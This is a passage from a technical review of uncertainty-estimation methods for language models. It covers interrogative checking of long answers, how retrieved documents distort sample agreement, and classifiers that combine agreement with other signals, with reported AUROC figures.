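This doesn't solve the desert problem, because no clarification would reduce the eight animals to one. All 2.08 nats therefore count towards the part of the uncertainty where the recommended action is to withhold the answer. A different check is needed to recognise that several answers are acceptable, such as whether each group of samples answers the question.

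*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) proposes a similar separation, but varies the input, the model and the random sampling one at a time and computes semantic entropy for each. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds an ambiguity signal to the uncertainty score. This improved error prediction but required a training set of questions labelled for ambiguity.

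Long answers also differ because each one includes different facts. Asking the model about each claim directly avoids this problem and helps when the statements in an answer depend on each other.

### One false statement that supports the next

A model generates each word based on the earlier ones. If a biography wrongly introduces an engineer as a footballer, the model is likely to add a club, a position and perhaps a national team. If eight of ten samples call him a footballer and also mention a professional debut, both claims have a support of 0.8. But the debut doesn't independently confirm the profession, because the model mentioned it as a result of having already written "footballer".

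Fan and colleagues describe a case in which the sampled biographies agreed closely on a false profession, but the model gave inconsistent answers when asked about the profession separately. Dependence on earlier text explains why the later details fit the profession, but not why the biographies all begin with the same wrong one. The request for a biography must have made one guess much more likely than the direct question did, so changing the prompt is an important part of the test.

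Their method, Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification (IUQ), works as follows:

1. Sample five long answers and split them into claims.
2. Write up to three questions about each claim.
3. Have the model answer each question several times without seeing the original text.
4. Ask the model how far these answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. One minus the average contradiction is the claim's faithfulness, F.
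5. Carry doubt forward from earlier claims, with less weight the further back they are.
6. Combine the result with S, the share of the long answers that entail the claim.

For claim i, the doubt carried forward is

W(i) = Σ (1 − F(j)) exp(−λ(i − j)),

where the sum runs over all claims j up to and including i, and λ controls how quickly the effect fades. If the profession has a faithfulness of 0.2 and λ is 0.5, the profession adds 0.8 to its own doubt, 0.49 to that of the next claim and 0.29 to the one after.

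The published formula for a claim's uncertainty is S × W, where S is the claim's support in the samples and W is how doubtful the claim is. This can't be right as a general rule, because if two claims are equally doubtful, the one with less support gets the lower uncertainty. Replacing S with 1 − S wouldn't work either, because a fabricated claim that appears in every sample would then have an uncertainty of zero. The reported results probably come from a different combination. For example, multiplying S by the claim's faithfulness would give a sensible confidence score.

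Fan and colleagues tested the method on six models, using 50 people from a biography set and 50 subjects from LongFact. These are the average AUROCs for individual claims:

| Score | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples that entail the claim | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Closeness in the claim graph | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

The improvement is small but appeared in nearly every comparison. With GPT-4o on biographies, closeness was ahead by 0.001.

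Most of the gain came from asking direct questions. Carrying doubt forward, so that one false claim counts against those that follow, added little. For the four models in a further test on biographies, the share of samples alone had an average AUROC of 0.825. Adding the questions raised it to 0.849, and then carrying doubt forward raised it to 0.856.

Unlike the question-based scores that Bouchard and colleagues tested, IUQ also compares the new answers with the original claim, so it can catch a false claim that the model consistently contradicts. A misconception can still pass both checks, because a model that firmly associates Sydney with being Australia's capital will probably name Sydney in the direct answers too. IUQ used about 47% more tokens than the claim graph.

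### Documents that make samples agree

Many systems search for relevant documents and put them in the prompt before the model answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model then generates every sample from a prompt containing the same documents, so the samples may agree because the model copied the same text each time.

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five axioms for how a document should change uncertainty and tests them on three question sets with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The table shows the axioms and the average degree uncertainty for Llama 2 on PopQA, before and after adding documents. The first four rows use documents from a keyword search, and the last uses deliberately irrelevant ones.

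| Case | Uncertainty should | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, document supports it | Fall | 0.22 to 0.05 |
| Same answer, document contradicts it | Rise | 0.29 to 0.10 |
| New answer, document supports it and contradicts the old one | Fall | 0.55 to 0.04 |
| New answer, document contradicts it and supports the old one | Rise | 0.32 to 0.13 |
| Same answer, document is irrelevant | Stay about the same | 0.26 to 0.31 |

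Uncertainty fell in both cases where it should have risen. For this test, Soudani and colleagues assumed the documents were correct and counted any wrong answer as contradicting them. In both cases, therefore, samples agreed more after retrieval even though the answer was wrong.

Irrelevant documents could have the same effect when the answer was allowed to change. Across all PopQA questions, they lowered Mistral's average degree uncertainty from 0.48 to 0.05, close to the 0.03 with relevant documents. This may be because Mistral replied in every sample that the document didn't contain the answer, which would count as agreement.

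The remedy is to check the answer against the document and adjust the uncertainty accordingly. In the version that uses NLI, the uncertainty is multiplied by

1.20 − 0.05 A − 0.05 B − 0.90 C,

where A is the probability that the answer without the document entails the one with it, B is the probability that the document entails the old answer, and C is the same for the new answer. If the answer doesn't change, so that A is 1 and B equals C, strong support of 0.95 multiplies the uncertainty by 0.25, while weak support of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.10. On PopQA, this raised the AUROC of Llama 2's eigenvalue score from 0.62 to 0.68. A model trained specifically to check claims against documents raised it to 0.72.

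The correction is only as reliable as the document. If a page wrongly gives Wembley as Manchester United's home stadium and the model repeats it, the corrected uncertainty score will be low. The score measures whether the answer follows from the source, which is useful when the source is trustworthy.

### Combining agreement with other signals

*Position*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that most uncertainty methods for language models are "just unsupervised clustering algorithms". According to the paper, these methods measure whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, so they miss errors the model repeats and may give users a false sense of safety.

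The description is fair, but agreement can still be useful evidence. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, and Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect errors of this kind. The objection is stronger against systems that show an answer whenever it has a low uncertainty score, without any other check.

One such check could be a classifier that combines agreement with other signals. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) combines 31 features of Mistral 7B's answers, including semantic entropy, similarity between embeddings, token probabilities, and whether the answer changes when the model reasons step by step or the question is reworded. Computing them all takes about 30 calls to the model. NLI-based semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.595, while the trained combination averaged 0.812.

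The size of this gain is misleading because the test pooled seven question sets with error rates from 27% to 85%. Based on the published counts and error rates, a score that used only a question's set would have an AUROC of about 0.78. Bera and colleagues didn't give the classifier the set names, and they normalised the features within each set, but other patterns in the features could still identify the set. When they trained and tested the classifier within one set at a time, AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.75.

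It is also hard to tell how much NLI contributed. The two entropy features that use it account for 19% of the classifier's feature importance, a measure of how much the classifier relies on each feature. But other features carry similar information, and no experiment removed only these two. The correctness labels are also noisy, because an answer counted as right if its embedding was similar enough to that of a reference answer, and embeddings can be very similar even when one key fact differs.

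*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) groups the sampled answers by meaning with an NLI classifier and turns the groups into the options of a multiple-choice question, along with "None of the above". The model then answers this question, and the confidence score is the probability it gives to the option containing the original answer. The method therefore uses agreement to form the options and relies on the model's own judgment to choose between them.

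With seven open models, the method had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 on TriviaQA and 0.82 to 0.85 on Natural Questions. Listing every sample as a separate option instead of grouping them lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.07 on TriviaQA and 0.06 to 0.11 on Natural Questions. Asking about only the original answer lowered it further in most cases. Cao and colleagues found that two extra samples were enough for competitive results, but the method needs token probabilities.
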